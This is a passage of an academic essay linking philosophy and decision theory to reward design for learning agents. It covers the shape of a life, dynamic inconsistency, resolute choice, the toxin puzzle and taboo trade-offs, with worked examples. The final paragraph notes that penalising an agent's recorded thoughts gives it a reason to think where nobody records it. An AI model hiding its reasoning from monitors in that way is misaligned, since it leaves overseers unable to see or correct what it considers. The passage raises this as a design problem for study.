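Loewenstein and Prelec's questions come closest to measuring considered preferences, because people saw both options in full before choosing. But the answers don't settle Velleman's claim. He stipulates that the moments in the two lives are equally good, which has to include the pleasure of looking forward and the relief of having something over with, and the experiments didn't hold those equal. Evidence that a life's shape matters in itself would have to come from people who accept that stipulation, compare the two lives side by side and still prefer the one that improves. So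 far, that evidence is mostly philosophers' reactions to examples, and Dorsey and Glasgow disagree even about the example of a weekend.

### What an objective has to record

Suppose a designer decides that shape matters and that a rising sequence of rewards is better than a falling one. The sequences 2, 5, 8 and 8, 5, 2 both add up to 15, so a plain sum doesn't distinguish them. Discounting gives the falling sequence the higher value. With γ = 0.9, the rising sequence is worth 2 + 4.5 + 6.48 = 12.98 and the falling one is worth 8 + 4.5 + 1.62 = 14.12.

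| Objective | 2, 5, 8 | 8, 5, 2 | What the state must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 15 | Current level |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 12.98 | 14.12 | Current level |
| Sum with the last moment doubled | 23 | 17 | Current level, and whether the history ends here |
| Sum of changes | 6 | −6 | Current level |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 5 | Current level and highest level so far |
| Average | 5 | 5 | Average so far and number of moments, as well as the current level |

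Rewarding improvement looks as if it needs a memory, but it doesn't. If the level of well-being is part of the state, a Markov reward can be the difference between the levels before and after a step. The trouble is what happens when the differences add up without discounting:

$$(w_2 - w_1) + (w_3 - w_2) + \dots + (w_n - w_{n-1}) = w_n - w_1$$

When each reward is the change in value from one moment to the next, the intermediate values cancel and the total depends only on the first and last. The sequences 2, 5, 8 and 2, 0, 8 both earn 6, although one person improved steadily and the other first lost everything. If the designer counts each loss double, the intermediate values no longer cancel and the second sequence earns −4 + 8 = 4, but the reward is still Markov. Discounting also prevents them from cancelling, but it favours early improvement. With γ = 0.9, jumping straight from 2 to 8 and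 staying there earns 6, while climbing through 5 earns 5.7.

Tracking a peak requires memory. Two people may both be at level 5 today, but the first once reached 8 and the second has never been above 5. If both now rise to 7, only the second sets a new peak. Adding the highest level so far to the state is enough to distinguish them. For an average, the state must include both the average so far and the number of moments. If the average so far is 5, a new moment at level 3 lowers it to 4.5 after three moments, but only to about 4.94 after thirty. The same moment would raise the sum, so an average can count extra pleasant years as a loss where a sum would count them as a gain. Bramble's suggestion about repeated pleasures would need a longer record that lists every kind of pleasure the person has already had.

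None of these additions distinguishes the two marriages, because the levels are identical throughout. The state would have to include whether this is still the same marriage and whether the earlier struggle led to the present happiness. A designer can add those facts for marriages, but careers, friendships and illnesses would each need something similar, and Velleman offers no rule for which connections count.

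Dorsey thinks one can value such connections and still add up moments, provided that a moment's value can depend on what happens at other times. On this view, the bad years in the marriage that recovered were less bad, even at the time, than the same years in the marriage that failed. *A new well-being atomism* likewise builds relations between moments into the value of each one. Velleman finds this hard to believe, because later success may make up for a miserable youth but doesn't make the youth any less miserable.

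It also keeps the sum but gives up the Markov property, because the reward for the first year of the marriage would depend on whether the couple were happy ten years later. The designer could hold back part of the reward until then, but with γ = 0.9 per year, that part would count only about 35% as much. To restore its full weight, the designer would have to make it about 2.9 times as large, and the state would have to record how long ago the bad year was.

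## Should an earlier plan bind when a fresh choice would differ?

Portmore's time-dependent rankings allow a broken promise to count 10 on the day itself and only 1 in advance. With those weights, the roofer may change his mind overnight. The evening before he is due at Mrs Hall's, all six possible breaches are still in the future, so letting her down would count 1 and letting the other five clients down would count 5. He therefore plans to let her down. By morning, letting her down counts 10 while the other five still count 5 together, so he would rather finish her roof, even though he has learnt nothing new.

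Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when an agent makes a plan, nothing unexpected happens, and the agent prefers to do something else when the time comes. If the roofer drops his plan, he is reoptimizing, which means picking whichever continuation looks best now, regardless of what came before. His earlier plan then matters only if it has changed what he can still do or what it will cost him.

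Reoptimizing is also how dynamic programming, a standard method, solves a Markov decision process. It starts at the last step and works backwards, finding the best action in each state. When each action leads to a known next state $s'$, the best return available from state $s$ is

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s') \right].$$

The formula doesn't include how the agent reached $s$ or what it had planned to do there. It doesn't need this information, because in this model a plan that is best at the start is still best at every later state it leads to.

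That agreement depends on how the agent discounts. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who divides a fixed stock of goods over time and may revise the plan at any moment. Let λ(*n*) be the weight the consumer gives to a satisfaction *n* days away. Strotz proved that the consumer always confirms the earlier plan only if each extra day of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion, so that λ(*n*) = γⁿ.

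Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 in five days or 15 in seven. If it weights a reward *n* days away by 1/(1 + *n*), the smaller reward is worth 10/6 = 1.67 today and the larger 15/8 = 1.88, so the agent plans to wait. On the fifth day, the smaller is worth 10 and the larger 15/3 = 5, so it takes the 10. If the agent instead discounts at a constant rate, with γ = 0.9 per day, the larger reward is always worth 15 × 0.81 = 12.15 for every 10 of the smaller, whether the smaller one is due today or in a month, so the agent keeps to its plan. Strotz thought that most people start life overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

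### Three people in one decision tree

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* compares three kinds of chooser using a simple example of dynamic inconsistency that Peter Hammond gave in 1976. A man is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. But once he starts, he will be addicted and will prefer to carry on.

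| Outcome | Value before he starts | Value once he is addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug, then stops | 10 | 4 |
| Never takes it | 6 | No longer possible |
| Takes the drug and carries on | 0 | 8 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes he will follow it. He starts, expecting a value of 10. At the second decision, carrying on is worth 8 to him and the alternative is worth 4, so he carries on, even though he valued that outcome at 0 when he began.

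A sophisticated chooser predicts that he would carry on, so he knows the outcome worth 10 isn't available. He chooses between 0 and 6, and takes the 6 by never starting. Strotz called this consistent planning. His other remedy was precommitment, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. If the man could pay 1 in advance for a clinic that would cut off his supply in time, he could get 9. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money.

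In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen defended a third approach. A resolute chooser decides on the best plan and carries it out, even if he would prefer something else when the time comes. He starts, then stops, and gets 10 without paying for a clinic.

Only the resolute chooser's second decision depends on history. Suppose somebody had secretly drugged another man until he was addicted. That man would face the same choice between 4 and 8, but he would have no earlier plan to stop. The naive and sophisticated choosers treat the two situations alike. They satisfy what McClennen calls separability, which requires choosing at each point as one would if the decision tree began there.

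The resolute chooser does best by the values in the first column, but by those in the second he gives up 8 for 4. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate for a year and then dies, leaving the next to decide for himself. In Hammond's example it is easy to side with the earlier view, because the addiction produced the later one. But a resolute roofer would stick to his evening plan and leave Mrs Hall without a roof, so anyone who thinks he should finish the roof has to trust the fresh choice over the plan.

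### The mother who tossed a coin

In the late 1980s, Hammond argued that rational agents value acts only by their consequences, and so consider only the consequences still open to them at every decision. From this principle and a consistency condition, he derived the main axioms of expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. In some decision tree, an agent who violates those axioms will plan one thing and do another, and may end up with a worse outcome than another available plan would have produced.

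Howard Raiffa illustrated the problem in 1968 with an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Anyone who draws a white ball chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Anyone who draws an orange ball gets a fixed prize. If that prize is also $1 million, many people plan to take the certain million, which guarantees them $1 million whatever they draw. If the orange prize is nothing, many plan to gamble, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But after someone draws a white ball, the options are the same in both versions. A person who made both plans but then ignores what an orange ball would have brought will make the same choice in both versions, and so must abandon one of the plans.

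Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the assumption that people should ignore the branches of a gamble that didn't happen. As Lotito explains, Machina thought a risk someone has already borne is gone in the sense that she has consumed it, but it can still matter to what she does next. The agents in his model therefore keep evaluating the whole gamble, and so they stick to their plans.

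His best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Expected utility theory can't represent this preference if the only outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it". If each is worth 1, the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, which is no better than giving the treat to either child without a toss.

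Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If his mother considered only the options still open, she would have to agree. The same reasoning would apply after every toss, so nobody would ever eat the treat. Even if she allowed only one extra toss, and only when Benjamin lost the first, his chance would rise from 1/2 to 3/4. In Machina's story, she tells him that he has had his chance.

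Someone who agrees with Hammond can accept the mother's answer by describing the outcomes more fully. Let "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" be worth 1 and "Abigail gets the treat without one" be worth 0.8, and likewise for Benjamin. The mother now has a reason to toss once and no reason to toss again, and she can choose afresh and get it right with only one bit of memory. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* makes a related criticism of Machina's approach. In its examples, people who seem bound by branches that never happened are responding to something else, such as an outside commitment or a decision that the tree leaves out. The mother, for instance, may have told both children that the toss would settle the matter.

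The fuller description works well for the treat, because fairness between the children is easy to name and record. It is less natural for the urn, where "nothing" would have to become "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed million". A theory that allows any such relabelling can fit almost any choice.

Philosophers still disagree about whether people who break the axioms do badly by their own standards. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom with money-pump arguments. In a simple one, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with C and $100, pays a dollar for each of three trades, and ends with C and $97. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that if someone cares about the pattern of risks for its own sake, acting on that concern can't be shown to be a failure by her own standards. McClennen's approach suggests that Alex could resolve beforehand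 to stop after two trades and then refuse the third, so this pump works only if he treats each offer as a new choice.

### Plans and resolutions

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, starts from the fact that people are planners. They have limited time to think and need to coordinate with each other and their future selves, so they can't keep reopening every question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he holds that there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. He adds a test based on whether the agent will regret the choice once the plan is over.

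Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer shows why the test is useful. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so one more step always looks worthwhile. If he always takes it, he ends up with $10 million and in excruciating pain, and would give the money back to return to 0. Suppose he planned to stop at setting 15, with $150,000. When he gets there, he will prefer 16. But if that preference is enough to make him move, it will be enough at 16 and 17 too, and he will regret where it leads. Bratman therefore thinks he should keep to his plan.

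Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a plan. They compare him with someone who interrupts an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing prevents her from finishing, but enough of them will. She has to stop at some point even though another second would be more pleasant, and it doesn't matter whether she chose that point in advance. On this view, her reason to stop is to finish the memo, and a plan is at most a convenient way to stop.

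Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), discusses a narrower kind of plan, the resolution, which someone makes in order to withstand desires she expects to have later. Suppose a woman resolves to run every morning and wakes to find it cold and dark. If she reconsiders, she may sincerely conclude that a day off would do her good, because temptation affects her judgement as well as her desires. Holton thinks it can be rational for her not to reconsider. She then runs without acting against a fresh judgement that staying in bed is best, since she hasn't made one. If she breaks her ankle, she should reconsider, because the resolution wasn't meant to overcome an injury.

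Bratman came to think that the usefulness of planning explains why people should be planners, but not why a person should keep a particular plan when dropping it would do no harm. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, adds that norms such as consistency and stability over time reflect what it takes for planners to govern themselves. Someone who drops each project as soon as another looks slightly better may satisfy all her momentary preferences without directing her own life. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that he has also moved away from the idea that rational people act against their present preferences. He now suggests that when a plan and a preference conflict, there may be rational pressure to change the preference. A sceptic can accept that governing oneself today requires attitudes that fit together today, and still ask why they must also fit the attitudes one had last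 week.

### When only the intention pays

David Gauthier's defence of resoluteness grew out of his work on cooperation. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted straightforward maximizers, who always do what serves them best, with constrained maximizers, who do their part in a mutually beneficial arrangement if they expect others to do theirs.

Suppose two farmers' crops ripen a week apart. Help with the harvest is worth 10 to the farmer who gets it and costs 4 to the one who gives it. The second farmer will help first only if she thinks the other will return the help, and she judges his character correctly with probability *p*. A constrained maximizer gets help with probability *p* and gains 10 − 4 = 6. A straightforward maximizer gets it only when she misjudges him, with probability 1 − *p*, and gains the full 10. The constrained maximizer does better on average if

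$$6p > 10(1 - p),$$

or when *p* is above 5/8. Gauthier concluded that if people can read each other well enough, it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, and rational to act like one when the time comes.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which abandoning a plan lets nobody else down. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and if she has it, she is paid the next morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is free to change her mind once she has been paid.

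Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But nobody has to drink to get the money, and anyone who plans to change her mind after midnight doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out the obvious tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist, promising someone else to drink it, or paying a hitman to enforce the plan. Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the action, rather than inner commands that people can issue at will. Here all the reasons favour having the intention and none favour drinking.

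Gauthier and McClennen say that rationality means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns. In the toxin puzzle, they say, someone who carries out useful plans will get the million, and if she did well to form the plan to drink the toxin, she should drink it. Bratman's regret test supports not drinking, because someone who leaves the toxin alone will have no reason to regret it the next day, whereas the self-torturer will regret going on.

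Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. Dynamic programming starts from the final choice, where drinking the vial is worth −$10,000 and leaving it is worth $0. The agent will therefore leave it, and an agent that knows this the night before can't intend to drink it. Comparing whole policies gives the opposite result, because drinking yields $990,000 and not drinking yields nothing. The two methods would agree in an ordinary Markov decision process, but here the morning's payment depends on what the agent is disposed to do that afternoon, so it isn't a Markov reward.

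### Is resoluteness rule worship?

In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of rule worship, because they would follow a generally useful rule even when they knew that breaking it would do more good. The same charge applies to someone who drinks the toxin when the money is already in her account and she agrees that drinking it will achieve nothing.

Gauthier and McClennen reply that she wouldn't have the money if she were the kind of person who reasons like that. Critics answer that useful dispositions can still produce irrational acts. In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and begs the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber leaves. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that what the man said under its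 influence was rational too.

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, argues that the critics' own view leaves people worse off. If people treat the rules of a shared practice as mere maxims, to follow only when that suits them, they have to settle for a result that everyone likes less. The two farmers, for example, harvest alone. This is a good argument for wanting to be people who keep to such rules, and for wanting others to be. But it doesn't give the farmer whose crop is already in, and who will never see his neighbour again, a reason to keep to them that he would recognise as his own.

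Bratman and Holton can answer the charge more easily because neither claims that a plan binds no matter what happens. Bratman's planner gives up a plan that has gone wrong, and Holton's runner merely declines to reopen a question when she is likely to answer it badly.

Even this limited pressure can support a terrible plan. John Broome discusses Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither choice is better, but they aren't equally good either. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because Isaac no longer trusts him. If Abraham sticks to a plan, he avoids that result by either staying home or going through with the sacrifice. Yet few people would want him to go through with it because he had already decided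 to.

### Costs and reasons

Many plans are worth keeping simply because breaking them has bad consequences. A traveller may lose a deposit, a colleague may already have done her half of the work, and a person who gives up too often may stop trusting her own resolutions. A designer can add these facts to the state and lower the reward for breaking the plan accordingly. An agent that chooses afresh at every step will then keep the plan whenever it should, and explaining why doesn't require a theory of resoluteness.

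Gauthier and McClennen need the plan to give a reason to follow it even when abandoning it carries no penalty, as in Kavka's contract, which rules out using promises or hitmen to enforce the plan. The designer could also record the intention in the state. But by the afternoon, the million is in the account whether or not the agent drinks the toxin, so the record gives the agent no reason to drink unless it also receives reward for carrying out intentions.

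A reward of that kind has side effects. In Hammond's example, a bonus of 5 for keeping a plan would raise the value of stopping from 4 to 9, which beats 8. But the agent could then earn the same bonus by planning to tie its shoelaces and doing so. A penalty of 5 for abandoning a plan would lower the value of carrying on from 8 to 3, which is below 4, but the agent would also learn to plan as little as possible. In either case the agent is still reoptimizing, and the designer has only made breaking a plan less rewarding, much as Odysseus's ropes and Strotz's salary arrangement changed what a later choice could achieve.

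The designer could instead leave the reward unchanged and have the agent rule out any action that conflicts with its plan before it compares the rest, as Nozick's side constraints rule out violating rights. That comes closer to resolute choice. But where keeping to the plan earns less reward than deviating from it, an ordinary learning algorithm will tend to train the agent to deviate.

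## Why do people condemn even thinking about some trade-offs?

An agent that rules out an option before comparing the others may still think about it. For some choices, people object to the thinking itself. Suppose a rich stranger offers Ben £1 million for his daughter. If Ben refuses on the spot, nobody thinks less of him. If he asks for the weekend to consider it and refuses on Monday, his daughter is just as safe, but his wife may never trust him the same way again.

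Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive, as well as difficult, to say what their children, their friendships or their loyalty to their country are worth in money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call such values sacred, meaning that a moral community treats them as infinitely important and refuses to compare them with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

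Which trade-offs are taboo depends on the rules that people apply to each part of life. People accept a price on a car because they expect market rules to apply to it. But citizens get one vote each, and parents are supposed to look after their children without charging for it. Putting a price on a vote or on parental care offends people because it applies market rules to a relationship that has different ones.

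### Outrage and cleansing

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists, and asked them to judge fourteen transactions. Five were routine, such as buying a house or paying a doctor. The other nine included selling votes, organs for transplant and the right to adopt orphans.

The researchers' measure of moral outrage combined anger at the transaction, a low opinion of anyone willing to permit it, and a wish to avoid or punish such people. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the routine ones. The libertarians hardly minded either kind, while the Marxists disliked even some of the routine ones.

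Moral cleansing means acting to reaffirm one's values after contact with a taboo thought. The researchers measured it by asking the students how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they saw the list of transactions and half afterwards. Those who answered afterwards were more willing on average, though they had done nothing wrong and nobody had accused them of anything. Willingness averaged 4.35 before the list and 5.68 after it among liberals, and 4.48 and 5.46 among conservatives.

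Tetlock and colleagues think that merely contemplating the list may have left the students feeling contaminated. They also accept a more ordinary explanation. The list may have made the people who want to sell such things look like a serious political force, which would be a good reason to volunteer against them.

### The hospital administrator

In a second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old who will otherwise die, or on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic versions, he must choose which of two dying boys gets the only available liver. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and takes a long time to think it over. Readers'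 outrage, again on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

| What Robert chooses | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Long thought helps Robert's reputation in the tragic case, whichever boy he saves. In the taboo case it harms his reputation, even if he saves Johnny, which nearly everyone thinks is right. Saving Johnny after long thought provokes about as much outrage as thinking hard about the two boys and letting one of them die. Readers were also more willing to punish Robert, by sacking him or ending a friendship with him, when he saved Johnny slowly (a score of 3.13) than when he did so quickly (1.66).

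Reading about somebody else's deliberation also affected moral cleansing. People who had read about a slow taboo decision were more willing to help a campaign for organ donation than those who had read about a quick one (an average of 5.33 versus 4.46).

Tetlock and colleagues explain this condemnation by saying that "to compare is to destroy". Part of being a parent or a friend is refusing to put a price on the relationship, so someone who seriously considers a price has already damaged the relationship, and the damage grows the longer they consider it.

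The experiment has a simpler possible explanation. When Robert decides slowly, he also finds the decision very difficult, which suggests that he came close to letting Johnny die, and people may be condemning him for that rather than for thinking about the trade-off. His choice also affects outrage more than how long he thinks. Spending the money on the hospital adds 3.63 points of outrage after a quick decision and 2.28 after a slow one. Long thought adds 1.92 points if Robert saves Johnny and 0.57 if he doesn't, and the 0.57-point difference was not statistically significant.

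### When slow thought helps

In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) proposed that observers treat the speed of a decision as a clue to motives. Observers infer from a quick decision that one motive was much stronger than the other, and from a slow one that the two were nearly equal. Deciding quickly should therefore make someone look especially good if the decision is good and especially bad if it is bad.

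They tested this on 119 people with a story much like the earlier one about two people who each return a wallet. Justin and Nate each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin quickly decides what to do, while Nate deliberates for a long time. Participants judged Justin's character to be better than Nate's when both men handed the wallet in, and worse when both kept the money. Once the researchers adjusted for how certain each man seemed, the effect of speed disappeared.

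Their next story didn't mention whether the decision was easy or difficult. A wealthy employer with a suspicious interest in Pamela's son offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy, and she takes either three seconds or three days to answer. The 553 readers judged her much more harshly if she accepted in three seconds than if she accepted after three days. If she refused, they liked the quick answer slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

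Critcher and colleagues also reran the story about Robert with 181 students and Tetlock's own wording. When Robert let Johnny die, they found the opposite of the original result. Readers wanted to punish him more if he had decided quickly (4.15 on a nine-point scale) than slowly (3.39). In another version, each reader compared a quick administrator with a slow one. Readers rated the quick one's character lower when both let Johnny die (5.19 against 6.13) and higher when both saved him (7.21 against 6.98).

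So thinking for a long time does seem to count against someone who then does the right thing. But the effect was small in the replication, and the side-by-side comparison drew readers' attention to speed. The replication didn't support the claim that long thought also makes a bad choice look worse.

The time someone takes to answer is a crude measure of what she considered. Critcher and colleagues point out that a person may answer quickly because she hasn't understood the question, or slowly because she has never met it before. People who settled their views on abortion years ago may be unfairly suspicious of someone who needs a week to decide. Virtue ethics admires people who are so attuned to a situation that they act fluently, and *Moral thinking, more and less quickly* argues that sorting mental processes into slow and fast is too imprecise to test that ideal.

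### Cooperating without looking

If deliberation is evidence of character, being someone who doesn't deliberate may be an advantage. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) modelled this idea as a game in *Cooperate without looking*. Their everyday example compares a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper with one who first asks how many pages it has.

In each round, player 1 receives an envelope containing her temptation to let player 2 down. The temptation is low ($c_l$) with probability $p$ and high ($c_h$) with probability $1-p$. She chooses whether to open the envelope, and then she cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees whether she looked and what she did, and decides whether to end the relationship. If he doesn't, there is another round with probability $w$. Cooperating gives player 1 a payoff of $a$ and player 2 a payoff of $b$. Defecting gives player 1 the temptation, which is always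 more than $a$, and gives player 2 a negative payoff $d$.

Suppose player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks. If she always cooperates without looking, she earns $a$ for an average of $1/(1-w)$ rounds. If she looks, she loses the relationship anyway, so she may as well take whatever the envelope holds. Never looking is therefore her best policy if

$$\frac{a}{1-w} \ge p\,c_l + (1-p)\,c_h.$$

A more tolerant player 2 leaves only when she defects. She can then open every envelope, and she will resist a high temptation only if

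$$\frac{a}{1-w} \ge c_h.$$

Let $a = 1$ and $w = 0.8$, so that the relationship is worth 5 to her. Let the temptation be 2 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. The average temptation is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4, which is less than 5, so she does best not to look if looking would end the relationship. But if player 2 is tolerant, she does better to open every envelope and defect whenever she finds a 12. That policy is worth

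$$\frac{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 12}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.8} = \frac{3.2}{0.36} \approx 8.9.$$

If player 2 gains 1 from cooperation and loses 5 from defection, he then averages 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 a round, so he would be better off without her. With a partner who never looks, he would expect to gain 5 in total. He therefore has good reason to leave anyone who opens the envelope, even if she cooperates this time.

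With the other numbers fixed, not looking matters only if the high temptation is more than 5 and no more than 17. At 5 or less, player 1 would resist it anyway, so looking does no harm. Above 17, the average temptation exceeds 5, so she does better to defect without looking. Hoffman and colleagues therefore expect taboos where temptations are large but rare and betrayal is very harmful, as with selling a child or betraying a country. They add that nobody has yet shown that real taboos fit this description.

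People don't have to work any of this out. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and some of these populations settled on not looking and on leaving partners who looked. In real life, people could follow this strategy because they feel that looking is wrong. But the argument requires that nobody can look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues defend this by noting that people who deliberate take longer, ask questions and sometimes blush.

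The game explains reactions to Pamela better than reactions to Robert. Hoffman and colleagues say people want politicians to think hard about how many lives a war would take, but distrust them for calculating what they themselves would lose. Robert is deciding whether to spend the million on other patients, not whether to keep it, so his long deliberation should have reassured readers. Perhaps they held it against him because the story mentions equipment and salaries but no patients who would benefit.

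In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied whether people avoid calculating the cost of cooperating. In one economic game, players chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In another, the researchers timed how long players considered the cost. Players calculated less when they knew others were watching how they decided, and observers trusted people more if they had helped without calculating. Jordan and colleagues concluded that people avoid calculating to signal trustworthiness, not just to save mental effort.

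That evidence is now weaker than it looked. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated one central result from each of 26 papers. For Jordan's paper, they used 1,826 participants instead of the original 735 and didn't find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Other results in Jordan's paper may still hold.

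Most of the people in these experiments were American students or online workers. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) tested a related idea by asking Israeli settlers and Palestinians about peace deals that would give up something sacred, such as land or the right of return. People who held those values were angrier when money was added to the deal, and less angry when the other side made a concession over one of its own sacred values. This supports the distinction between taboo and tragic trade-offs outside the United States, but it doesn't test whether people think worse of someone for considering a trade-off longer.

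### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976) that some thoughts are out of place even when they lead to the right act. In his example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams said that if the man saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many", and she might have hoped that the first would be enough.

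Williams objected to what this husband needed to think before he could act, so timing the decision wouldn't necessarily reveal the fault. The husband isn't weighing his wife against money, or even hesitating for long. Peter Railton (1984) replied that consequentialists can agree he shouldn't stop to calculate, since people who love each other without calculating may make the world better. Like the envelope game, this reply defends not calculating by its results, though the wife in Williams's example may still feel that its results are the wrong reason to value it.

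Joseph Raz gave a more exact account of leaving a consideration out in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), where he defined an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife to decide about their son's education only by what is good for the son. Suppose one school would benefit the boy by 3, but Colin would lose 5 in money and comfort. Colin would reject the school if he weighed everything equally. Counting his son's interests double would lead him to accept it, by 6 to 5, but he would reject it again if his loss rose to 7. His promise instead excludes his own loss from the decision, so he can ignore whether it is 5, 7 or 70, provided that the promise covers losses of that kind.

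But an exclusionary reason forbids Colin only to *act* on the cost, not to think about it. Player 1 could open the envelope, find a 12 and cooperate anyway, and Raz would not object. The taboo also forbids thinking about the trade-off. Tetlock and colleagues draw on a different idea, from Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), that refusing to compare friendship with money is part of being a friend. On this view, Ben failed as a father by spending the weekend deliberating, whatever he decided on Monday.

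### Does the taboo only hide the comparison?

Economists reply that resources are scarce, so somebody has to make these comparisons. If the new equipment would have saved four other patients, the version of Robert whom readers liked best let four people die to save one, and he could have discovered this only by thinking about the trade-off.

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) summarises research that gives this objection some support. People often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. If Robert's choice is redescribed as "Johnny or four other patients", thinking about it for a long time should start to look responsible, although nothing in the hospital has changed. Institutions already treat such trade-offs as routine. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence compares the cost of a new treatment with the healthy years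 of life it is likely to add before recommending it to the public health service.

People can keep part of the taboo by dividing the work. A committee sets budgets in advance, and the surgeon who treats Johnny never asks what his treatment costs. Johnny's parents can then trust the surgeon completely. The committee still has to weigh patients' lives against money, and it will look heartless whenever a newspaper reports its minutes.

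A taboo may also survive without protecting anything. In the signalling model of *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people contribute to a shared project because it shows others that they will reciprocate trust. The project's benefit doesn't appear in any of the conditions for equilibrium, so people can keep contributing even if the benefit is zero. Hoffman and colleagues argue similarly that people who call for bans on taboo choices such as euthanasia gain trust by doing so, while everyone else bears the burden.

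### Rewarding what an agent considers

Suppose two Roberts both save Johnny on Friday, but only one has spent the week working out in his head what else the money could buy. As with the two returned wallets, a reward that depends only on the external history is the same for both.

The envelope game avoids the problem by making looking an action that player 2 can see. A designer can do the same by recording what the agent looks up or computes before it acts. An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to leave the envelope shut unless looking is penalised or someone else reacts to it. Otherwise, looking can't lower its expected return, because it can always ignore what it learns.

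Suppose player 2 is tolerant, so that looking is worth about 8.9 and not looking is worth 5. A penalty of $k$ for each look makes not looking the better policy if

$$\frac{3.2 - k}{0.36} < 5,$$

which requires $k$ to be more than 1.4. If the high temptation were 16 instead of 12, the penalty would have to be more than 2.2. Any fixed penalty is therefore a price that a large enough temptation makes worth paying, and a taboo with a price is just another trade-off. To avoid setting one, the designer has to remove looking from the available actions altogether.

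The record must also show what the agent was thinking about, not only for how long, because long thought counted in Robert's favour when he was choosing between two boys. People also base blame on intentions, which would need their own record. Penalising recorded thoughts also gives the agent a reason to think where nobody records it, and Player 2 would then learn nothing from a sealed envelope.

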